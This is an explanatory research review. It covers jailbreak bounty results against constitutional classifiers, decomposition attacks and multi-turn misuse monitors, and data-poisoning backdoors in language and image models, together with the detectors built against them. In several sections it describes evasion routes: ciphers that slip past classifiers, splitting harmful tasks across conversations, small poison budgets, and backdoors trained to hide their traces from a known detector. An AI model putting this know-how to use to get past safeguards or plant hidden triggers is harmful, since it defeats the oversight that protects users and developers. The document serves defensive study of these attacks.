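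Anthropic paid people to attack four versions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
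| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves computation, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a large model. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement, but that is relative to the 0.38% published in 2025. The improvement over the version of the old system in this table is about a third.

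The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were as weak as the first, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't. The 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty had found universal ones for the preceding version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

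### What it costs to get past the classifier

The loss of quality protects a defender only if it affects the attacks that evade detection. In 2025 the loss could be severe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two disguising attacks, of the kind that exposed the first system's weaknesses, reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

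Zhu and colleagues compared evasion with lost accuracy on three newer models, using 25 harmful biology prompts and the latest deployed classifier. Most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier, regardless of how much they damaged the answers. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. These rates may overstate the ciphers' success, because any exchange the classifier let through counted as evasion, even if the model refused or gave a garbled answer.

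The strongest attack evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of the prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier more often did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks lowering the quality of a model's output when they argue that the model is safe to release.

Small losses can still matter if a project has many steps and every one must be right. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of such a project to argue that partial protection greatly reduces the help an attacker gets. If we apply the same idea to the average losses that Zhu and colleagues measured, an attacker who needs ten independent correct answers would have about 2% of the unattacked model's chance of success with Haiku 4.5, and about 45% with Opus 4.6. An attacker who can check answers and ask again would do better.

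### Harm that no single answer contains

Even a perfect judge of single answers can miss an attack in which no single answer is harmful. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes an "inferential adversary", who asks permitted questions and works out forbidden information from the replies. The theorem that effective attacks must differ from ordinary use doesn't cover this attack, because it concerns harm in the model's output, and here the harm arises later, when someone puts the answers together.

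Suppose 10,000 people a month ask how a common laboratory filter works, and one of them is collecting pieces of a weapons process. If that person's question looks like everyone else's, no detector that sees only this exchange can do better than chance. Refusing to answer would stop the attacker but also turn away the other 9,999 people. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* formalizes this tradeoff between guaranteeing against such leaks and giving useful answers.

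*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task into parts. It used 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models tended to refuse and small open models tended to get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, and between 1.3% and 18.7% with each of four jailbreaks. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%. Splitting had less of an advantage over ordinary jailbreaks on models that refused less. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, splitting reached 82.0%, while the best ordinary jailbreak reached 88.7%.

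Splitting also lowers performance. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which three capable models had agreed when they answered without refusing, so 50.6% is probably well below what GPT-5 could do without safeguards. GPT-5 still refused some of the pieces, and a weaker model had to assemble the rest. But the pieces were much harder to detect than jailbreaks. In the activations of Llama-3-8B (2024), most pieces lay near harmless questions, while the jailbreaks lay near questions that models refuse.

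A monitor that reads the whole conversation can catch much of what a judge of single answers misses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated conversations in which an agent completes a harmful task split into three to thirteen requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated these conversations from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

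They were much worse at flagging attacks at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the attacker's goal, typically a span of about ten messages. An earlier flag interrupts work that is still harmless, and a later one can't recover data the agent has already sent. Every monitor did poorly by this standard. An attacker can also spread the requests over several conversations, so a monitor that covers only one conversation never receives them all.

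## Do stronger backdoors need more visible tampering with training data?

More tampering makes a backdoor stronger up to a point, but the amount needed to reach that point can be too small for a defender to notice. In image classifiers, extra poisoned examples make a backdoor more reliable and harder to remove, but they also make the trained model easier to flag. In language models, a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor, however large the training set is. Attackers can sometimes also make each poisoned example less noticeable without making the backdoor work less often.

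### How data poisoning works

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor without direct access to the model. The attacker chooses a trigger and a behaviour, and puts examples that pair the two where developers will collect them. When the developers train the model as usual, it learns any pattern that predicts the answers in the training data, so it learns to rely on the trigger.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label negative film reviews as positive when they contain a trigger, such as a mention of umbrellas. The attacker can add the trigger to negative reviews in the training data and label them positive. Lyu calls this a dirty-label attack and notes that anyone who reads the examples closely can see that the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that really are positive. Every label is then correct, but the model is less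 likely to learn the trigger, because the rest of the review already predicts the label.

A defender can notice poisoned examples that look odd to a reader or a filter. Poisoned examples that look ordinary one at a time may still form a separate group in the activations of one of the model's later layers.

### Finding the group

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the search for such a group into a calculation:

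1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the features of all its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

The method works because a few distant examples can add a lot of variation in one direction. If the poisoned share is ε, the gap between the clean and poisoned averages is Δ, and both groups have an ordinary variance of σ², then

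variance along the gap = σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

With σ = 1, a gap of 10 and 5% poison, the variance along the gap is 5.75, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the poison stands out. If only 0.05% of the data is poisoned, the variance is 1.05, and random variation could hide the difference. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition is met when the gap is at least 11 standard deviations at 5% poison, or 24.5 at 1%.

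They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark as the trigger. Stronger backdoors were easier to clean up. Among the 16 main results, filtering missed between 7 and 57 poisoned images for the five backdoors that worked less than 90% of the time, and at most three for the other eleven. The weakest backdoor worked 74.2% of the time, and filtering missed 57 of its 250 images. Doubling the number of poisoned images raised its success rate to 89.8%, and filtering missed only 7 of the 500. The remaining images did little harm. Even when 57 were left in the data, the trigger worked on the retrained model only 2% of the time.

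The defender has to guess the amount of poison, and the method removes 1.5 times that amount from every label. At 5% poison, it discards at least 3,500 clean images out of 50,000.

The link between strength and detection also depends on a gap between the features of poisoned and clean data, which some attacks avoid creating. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the same detection method to sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. In most cases it found none of the poisoned images, even though the defender knew which category to search. The features of the poisoned and clean images were barely separated. Strong attacks may also need little poisoned data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on code models reached 100% success, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

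*TraceGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of images and captions. Poisoned examples have to pull training in the same direction, so they should share some pattern. The filter suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations without needing to know the poisoning rate. But legitimate examples share patterns too, and the paper lists adaptive attacks and false alarms on clean collections among its main limitations.

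### Too much poison or too little

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a tradeoff most directly in *Pick your Poison*. They argue that an attacker who plants many poisoned images gets a backdoor that survives repair but is easy to detect, while one who plants few gets a backdoor that is hard to detect but does not survive repair. They think earlier work made defences look weaker than they are by testing detection and repair separately.

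Their detector examines the finished model, not the training data. It searches for a pattern that causes the suspect model, but not a repaired copy, to give the wrong label. They trained clean and poisoned models and used AUROC to measure how well the detector separated them. The simplest attack, BadNets, adds a small patch to mislabelled images.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Detector's AUROC |
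|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet (1.23 million images) | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.33% | 93% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, detectability rose little once the attack worked nearly every time. Correct labels didn't help the attacker evade this detector. A clean-label version of the attack needed 750 images to reach 60% success, at which point the AUROC was 0.81. Each example was less suspicious, but the finished model was easier to flag than one with the 5-image attack, which succeeded more often.

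The repair method retrains the model on a small set of images that the defender trusts. It moves the model's features away from their old positions while changing its weights little and preserving its accuracy on the trusted images. On CIFAR-10, a model with 10 poisoned images in its training data lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy during repair, and one with 2,000 lost nearly 2 points. Using 1% of the training data as the trusted set, Lukas and Kerschbaum cut the success rate of all six attacks they tested on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less. On ImageNet, they needed 2.5% of the training data.

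The results on ImageNet with only 1% trusted data show how repair and detection complement each other. The attacks' triggers range from patches to reflections and slight warping.

| Attack on ImageNet | Success | Detector's AUROC | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 0.97 | 20% |
| A-Patch | 75% | 1.00 | 48% |
| Refool | 74% | 1.00 | 3% |
| A-Blend | 56% | 0.95 | 44% |
| Adv | 46% | 0.55 | 7% |
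| WaNet | 20% | 0.63 | 2% |

The detector had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the three attacks that kept at least 20% success after repair. Repair cut the success rates of the two attacks that mostly escaped the detector to 7% and 2%. A defender who repaired every model and rejected those the detector flagged would therefore have stopped or badly weakened all six attacks.

Across the six attacks, success and detectability have a rank correlation of about 0.75 on ImageNet and about the same on CIFAR-10. This is some of the better evidence that stronger attacks are easier to detect, though six attacks are too few to establish a correlation. There are also clear exceptions, such as Adv on CIFAR-10, which succeeded far more often than Refool (98% versus 38%) but was about as detectable (AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.70).

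These results have other, more important limits. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 may make few detections at a low false positive rate. The repair figures come from single runs, and the researchers made the ImageNet models by fine-tuning clean ones on poisoned data. The tradeoff also applies only to attackers who can change only the training data, since an attacker who controlled the training process kept at least 75% success after repair, and the detection AUROC was at most 0.66.

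### A few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. If a backdoor needed a fixed percentage of the data instead, larger models would be harder to poison, and the tampering would grow with them. In this collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The larger models got proportionally more clean data, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs.

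The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and by the end of training the increase was more than 200. Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing vulnerable code.

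Smaller experiments extended the result somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at the trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The poisoned share needed was therefore 5% to 9% of the smaller dataset but less than 0.1% of the larger one. They found the same pattern with a more serious behaviour, when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests if the trigger was present.

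These backdoors worked reliably right after poisoning, but further training often removed them. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of answering in English cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Llama, enough clean fine-tuning reduced success to near zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Lukas and Kerschbaum, by contrast, found that more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove, although their defender had far less clean data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

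The number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always constant either. In *Pick your Poison*, BadNets had a 69% success rate with 5 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but 3% with 100 on ImageNet. More complex behaviour may also require more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks meant to make models take harmful actions as agents. On one test set, success was low even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about 600 times the rate that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish.

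### Looking for 250 documents

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, or 1,680 each on average. If ordinary documents are about as long, a defender who reads a random sample faces these odds:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned document in every | 29,000 | 619,000 |
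| Chance of finding one among 10,000 documents | 30% | 1.6% |
| Documents to read for a 95% chance | 86,000 | 1.9 million |

These figures assume that the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight. The attack works equally well on both models, but searching the larger model's training data takes about 22 times as much reading. Methods that look for poisoned documents as a separate group have a similar problem. At a poisoned share of 0.00016%, Tran and colleagues' condition would require a gap of about 1,900 standard deviations between the poisoned and clean groups. A smaller gap might be enough, but detection wouldn't be guaranteed.

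An automatic filter is in a better position, because it can check every document and a false alarm does little harm. A developer loses almost nothing by discarding 1% of the clean text. The filter could also miss some of the poison and still work. If it caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, which weren't enough in this study. The attacker could compensate by planting 625, so the main question is whether the filter can detect the poison at all. Examples that teach a model to write gibberish have to contain gibberish, so a suitable filter might well have caught the ones used here. Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work.

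The filters that developers use to prepare web text for training may not be suitable for catching poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published poison collections and clean counterparts through these filters. The share of poisoned text that got through was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share of clean text, and in some tests it was higher. A perplexity filter removed a little of one collection, which used a rare word as its trigger, but the published pipelines don't include that filter. Those pipelines select text for quality, and poisoned text can be well written.

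Filters that look for unusual examples can fail too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half, with an F1 score of 0.378. Several other recent attack papers, including *Phantom Transfer* (2026), report that poisoning can succeed with inconspicuous data.

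Tampering may be easier to notice before the data reaches the developer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training collection, because crawlers miss many pages and filters discard most of what the crawlers find. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages. Website operators might notice a campaign of that size even if the developer never could. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

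### What people notice

Counting poisoned examples doesn't measure how odd each one looks. Researchers usually estimate that with automatic scores. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compares those scores with human judgement for ten backdoor attacks on a film-review classifier, each with a 5% poisoning rate. Five were existing attacks or variants of them, with triggers such as an inserted sentence or a biblical style. The other five were subtler versions, each using one narrow feature of writing style.

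Seven students looked at pages with ten poisoned and ten clean reviews and picked out those that seemed odd. The table shows the share of poisoned reviews they missed, counting each student's judgement separately.

| Original trigger | Success: original | Success: subtler version | Missed: original | Missed: subtler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 72.0% | 22.1% | 72.1% |
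| Sentence structure | 80.6% | 99.8% | 37.9% | 64.3% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 99.7% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 97.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Plain paraphrase | 10.9% | 83.3% | 93.6% | 76.4% |

You and Lowd conclude that earlier attacks involved a trade-off between success and subtlety and that theirs did not. They report an average gain of 13.9 percentage points in success, but that comes entirely from the last row, where the original attack had no deliberate style to serve as a trigger and hardly worked. In the other four rows, the share of poisoned reviews that people missed rose by 24 points while average success stayed about the same, though success fell a lot in the first row. Across all ten attacks, success and the share missed have a rank correlation of about −0.4. People therefore tended to notice the stronger attacks more often, but ten attacks are too few to establish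 a general pattern.

The students probably did better than real reviewers would, because they had practised on examples and half the reviews they saw were poisoned. Each figure is based on only 20 reviews per attack.

The automatic scores often didn't match the students' judgments. The inserted sentence got the best ParaScore, which measures how well a paraphrase matches its original, even though students caught that trigger most often. Across the ten attacks, ParaScore's rank correlation with the share that students missed is only 0.09. The change in perplexity had a higher correlation, about 0.48, but it ranked the biblical style as more natural than the tweet style, even though students missed the tweet style more often. Scores like ParaScore alone are therefore weak evidence that an attack is stealthy.

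Two of the existing attacks were supposed to keep their labels correct, but the students agreed with only 69% of the labels for the attack that inserted a sentence and 18% for the one that changed sentence structure, compared with 93% for clean reviews. You and Lowd think wrong labels made these attacks more successful. If so, some of their strength came from visible tampering. Visible tampering wasn't essential, though, because the subtler version of the sentence-structure attack had a higher success rate, and the students agreed with all its labels.

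An attack that people notice can still get past a defence that examines features. CUBE groups training examples by their features and removes suspicious groups. People caught most of the reviews containing the inserted sentence, but CUBE reduced that attack's success only from 95.7% to 95.2%. It cut the tweet-style attack's success from 95.9% to zero, although people missed more than half of those reviews. The subtler version of the tweet-style attack had a narrower trigger, which helped it evade both people and CUBE, but CUBE still cut its success by more than half, to 38.9%.

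## Do stronger backdoors leave more traces in the trained model?

Stronger backdoors sometimes leave more traces in a trained model, but the relationship is inconsistent and an attacker can eliminate it. In one set of language model experiments, longer training made a backdoor both more reliable and easier to detect in the activations. But in an older text classifier, training that was either less or more aggressive than usual tended to make backdoors harder to find. Attackers who knew which trace a detector measured could often remove it without weakening the backdoor, although some evidence usually remained elsewhere in the model.

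### Three ways to inspect a finished model

People who download a model can rarely see its training data, so they can't screen it for poisoned examples. They can still look for a backdoor in the model itself by reconstructing the trigger, examining the weights or watching the activations.

Trigger reconstruction is a search for a text that makes the model misbehave. With a classifier, the defender picks a label that an attacker might want and looks for a text t that pushes clean inputs towards that label. The search minimises the loss

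L(t) = average of −log p(chosen label | x with t added)

over clean inputs x that belong to another label. If the model gives the chosen label a probability of 0.9 on every input, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. The search follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to t would change the loss, and the defender repeats it for every label. No ordinary phrase should turn nearly every negative review into a positive one, so a text with a very low loss suggests a backdoor.

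Weight-based detection needs no inputs. In one version, the defender trains many models, half of them with backdoors, and describes each layer's weights by their minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation. A classifier then learns from these summaries to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Other versions subtract the weights of a trusted original from those of a suspect fine-tuned copy and examine the difference.

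Activation monitoring uses the same kinds of probes and anomaly detectors that defenders use against jailbreaks. It can catch a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for auditing one.

### Gentler and harsher training both hide backdoors

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues tested how the way an attacker trains a model affects detection. They used RoBERTa (2019), a small language model, and two datasets, one for judging sentiment and one for recognising hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, reconstruct triggers. The third classifies models by the weight summaries described above, and it learned from 100 models trained with typical settings.

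All three detectors did fairly well on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 100% |

Yan and colleagues then planted each backdoor in three ways. Moderate training used typical settings and stopped when the backdoor worked 70% of the time. Gentle training used less poisoned data and smaller weight updates, and stopped at the same success rate. Harsh training used larger updates and continued long after the backdoor worked.

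In 12 of 18 comparisons (two datasets, three triggers and three detectors), both gentle and harsh training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Gentle training evaded PICCOLO better, while harsh training did better against the other two detectors. PICCOLO already caught almost nothing on the sentiment dataset after moderate training, so its detection rate could hardly fall in those three comparisons.

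The results for trigger reconstruction make sense if we consider how the loss varies across possible trigger texts. The search moves step by step toward texts with lower loss and flags the model if the loss gets low enough. Yan and colleagues mapped the loss for texts near the true trigger of one of their backdoors.

| Training | Ground around the true trigger | Loss at the true trigger | Why the search succeeds or fails |
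|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Slopes towards it | About 5.0 | The search can get there, but the hollow is too shallow to raise an alarm |
| Moderate | Slopes towards it | About 0.6 | The search gets there and finds a deep hollow |
| Harsh | Mostly flat | Not stated | The search has no slope to follow |

As training becomes more intense, the backdoor first becomes easier to detect, because the dip in the loss at the trigger deepens, and then harder, because the loss around the dip flattens. Yan and colleagues had expected intense training to make detection harder, because a model that fits the trigger too closely should respond to the exact trigger but not to similar texts.

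However, the loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. When a two-label classifier picks the attacker's label, the loss is below 0.7. If that happens 70% of the time, the remaining cases would need an average loss of about 15 for the overall average to be 5.0. In those cases, the model would typically give the attacker's label a probability below one in three million. That seems far too confident for a gently trained model, so the map probably doesn't measure the backdoor the same way the success rate does. The paper also names two different datasets for this case study. The detection results don't depend on the map, but these problems make the explanation for gentle training less certain.

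The weight classifier failed on harshly trained models for another reason. It had learned what backdoors look like after typical training, and these models looked different. Harsh training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, so by that measure it left a larger trace. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors of varying intensity.

Gentle and moderate training stopped at the same success rate, so backdoor strength can't explain the difference in detection between them. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that image classifiers became easier to flag as the amount of poisoned data grew, but Yan's results show that other training choices can matter as much. Yan's results come from one small model and backdoors that only change a label, and the paper reports detection rates for these models but not false alarm rates.

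### Reconstructing a trigger in a language model

A chatbot has no short list of labels to try, so a defender needs other clues about what to search for. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for backdoored language models. These models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, so the scanner first tries to make the suspect model repeat some of it. It then looks for unusual attention and output patterns when a possible trigger is present. According to The Hacker News (2026), a backdoored model attends to the trigger in isolation and its output becomes much less random.

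Partial or approximate triggers often work too, so a search can succeed without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could make backdoored models give harmful answers.

Some of these clues might be clearer in stronger backdoors. A backdoor that always forces the same reply should reduce randomness more than one that leaves the model many ways to misbehave. But a backdoor can work reliably without leaking its training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested only the leakage step, on six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They sampled 2,000 texts from each version and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared in these texts than in texts from the original model. No trigger token ranked higher than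 2,950th, even though four of the six backdoors worked at least 94% of the time.

Leakage is also little help when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and that one would not have activated the backdoor.

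### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned copies of it, but no examples of backdoors.

If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that process this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar measures the effect on token k at one place in the network, called a site, as

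s(k) = average size of ΔW × x(k)

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean copy, and x(k) is the list of numbers by which the original model represents the token at that point. The average covers the matrices at the site.

This measure alone is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean copies had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in clean copies:

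z(k) = (s(k) − average clean score of k) / standard deviation of clean scores of k

The method ranks tokens by their highest z-score across ten sites in the first nine layers and reports the top one. In a test on three backdoors, it found the trigger every time with this standardisation and never without it.

Khilar tested the method on models that agree with a user's wrong answer when a trigger phrase is present. The training data also contained similar phrases without the misbehaviour, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting frequent phrases. After fixing the procedure, Khilar ran it on new backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

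| Attacker | Trigger token ranked first | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no effort to hide | 14 of 14 models | About 1.00 |
| Avoids changing the earliest layers | 12 of 14 | About 1.00 |
| Hides the backdoor in layers the method doesn't read | 0 of 16 | 0.77 or 1.00 on average, depending on the version |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |

The last attacker knew the detection method completely and evaded it. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions was 0.88 with or without the evasion. So the backdoor could work without the trace that revealed every ordinary backdoor.

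But the attacker did not remove the trace everywhere. In all eight of these models, a trigger token still ranked first at one or more sites. It fell from first place only when the method took the maximum across sites, because other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Khilar suggests reporting one candidate per site, ten in all, and says this would have found the trigger in every case. That may be too optimistic, because for one of the two trigger phrases the site was in layer 12, outside the range the standard method reads. Khilar also did not measure how many false alarms the longer list would cause in clean models.

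Other tests suggest that the trace has little to do with how well the backdoor works. Attack success was still 0.97 after every weight the method reads had been restored to its original value. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though an attempt to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it. A defender who finds such a trace learns something about the model's training, but not whether the backdoor still works.

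All of this evidence comes from very small samples and very small models, none with more than half a billion parameters. The 14 ordinary backdoors use only six trigger phrases, and the eight models that evaded the method use only two. Each setting has only one training run. In earlier work that Khilar cites, a different weight-based detector had a perfect AUROC on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Larger models may have more room to hide a backdoor, so perfect detection in these small models is weak evidence about current chatbots.

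### The same backdoor can leave different traces

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods that use weights, activations or outputs on the same backdoors. Each method produces a ranked list of tokens that should indicate what fine-tuning changed. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, a good method ranks "whale" or a related word near the top.

The best weight-based method ranked such a word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Half of these settings used versions of the backdoors trained to show no sign of the behaviour on ordinary prompts. This training barely affected the weight-based method, but it hid the backdoors from methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text. One backdoor, which brought up whales when a user asked about classical music, worked on 79% of music prompts before this training and 80% after it. The highest-ranked whale word moved from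 4th to 3rd in the weight-based list, but from 61st to 2,012th in an activation-based list.

Two other changes had the opposite effect. One rearranged the model's weights without changing anything the model computes, so the backdoor was as strong as before, but the top whale word fell from 1st to 101st in the weight-based list. The other confined the backdoor to matrices that the weight-based method doesn't use, and the top whale word fell to 261st. The comparison of outputs still ranked a whale word first after each change.

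No detection method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend checking a model's weights together with its activations or outputs. But each evasive model they tested used only one kind of evasion, and a model that used both might evade both kinds of method.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers, and found that some apparent successes were false. One method designed to find triggers ranked several of them first or second, but it ranked them just as high in the control models, where the triggers had no effect. It had found words that appeared often in the training data. For a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the best weight-based method found words typical of refusals, but in one version of the experiment it ranked those words just as high in the control. Without such controls, a method that only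 detects the effects of fine-tuning can seem to detect backdoors.

### Do longer-trained backdoors stand out more?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tracked one backdoor as training made it more reliable. It compared four detectors that look for unusual activations with a new method that doesn't use activations.

The new method, functional attribution, checks whether a model handles an input in the same way as examples the defender trusts. Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A small change to its weights that makes it worse at recognising wings should increase its loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. The same change should hardly affect a picture that the model labels "aeroplane" only because of a planted checkerboard pattern. The defender makes many small random changes to the weights and calculates

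score(x) = average over trusted examples z of the correlation between the loss on z and the loss on x

For a suspect input x, the loss measures how far the altered model moves away from the original model's answer. A low score means the trusted examples don't explain that answer.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor's stealth produces this signal. To go unnoticed, a backdoor must not interfere with normal performance, so it should rely on directions of weight change that hardly affect normal answers. Clean examples rely mostly on other directions. If the two sets of directions did not overlap at all, the correlation would be close to zero. In practice they do overlap, and the researchers analyse how much overlap there can be before the method fails.

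They tested language models from 2024 with backdoors that produce a fixed hostile reply. The simple trigger is a short string, and the contextual trigger is a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer. In the last row, the attacker also trained the model to make its activations look normal. The three columns on the right give AUROCs.

| Backdoor | Training examples | Success | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
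|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden activations, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 100% | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

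For the simple trigger, stronger backdoors were easier to detect in the activations. In Llama, the backdoor's success rate rose from 48% to 99%, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.790 to 0.973. The researchers scored only triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply, so failed attempts can't explain the increase. This is some of the most direct evidence that stronger backdoors leave larger traces.

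The contextual trigger shows that a strong backdoor can still be hard to detect. This backdoor worked 97% of the time, but two distance-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.554 and 0.581, close to chance. To recognize this trigger, the model has to infer a user's job from ordinary text, which may not require unusual activations. A fourfold increase in training examples made the simple trigger easier to detect, but the contextual one was still hard to detect after another fourfold increase.

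Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every row, whatever the backdoor's strength. But the attacker in the last row trained the model to evade activation detectors, not functional attribution, so the perfect score there doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker trying to evade it. Functional attribution also needs a set of examples on which the defender trusts both the model's reasoning and its answers, and it takes much more computation than an activation detector. Keenan and colleagues propose screening inputs with a detector that takes less computation, then using functional attribution to check the suspicious ones.

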